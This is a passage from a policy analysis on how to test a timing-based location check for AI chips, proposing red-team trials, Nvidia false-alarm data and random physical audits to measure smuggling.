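An independent red-team trial, in which hired experts try to defeat the check, would provide the missing values of *F* and *c*. The team would need everything a dishonest holder has, including the chips, the building and the local network. It could report how much money and time it spent, how many chips it hid and how much each additional chip cost to hide, without publishing the method. If hiding each additional chip cost more than a smuggler's markup, supporters could fairly say that the check stops smuggling rings and makes a large state programme expensive.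 If one inexpensive discovery worked on every chip of a model, sceptics would be right that the check doesn't stop states, and it might not stop rings that could buy the discovery.

A successful attack would be more conclusive than a failed one. Even if a team failed 30 times in a row, its true chance of success per attempt could still be nearly 10%. A state might also have better equipment than the team. The trial that Lucid Computing is preparing on two H100 servers would be a useful start, but a test on their 16 chips can't show how a check performs across a large fleet.

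Nvidia could supply the false-alarm rate by publishing how often machines at their declared locations in the fleet it monitors would fail a timing check, how long the failures last and whether they affect whole buildings. Separate figures for Malaysia, Thailand and the Gulf would be especially useful. A cooperative owner could help measure the detection rate by moving some chips to another country with the regulator's permission, but without telling the people who run the check.

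A random physical audit would measure how many chips are missing, which statistical models of smuggling can't do. Suppose BIS drew 3,000 chips from sales records around the world and had inspectors find each one. If 2% were missing, the audit would measure that share to within about half a percentage point. Some missing chips would turn out to be broken, legally resold or badly recorded, so inspectors would have to trace them before counting any as smuggled. Comparing the result with the timing check's alarms for the same chips would show how many missing chips the check had failed to flag.
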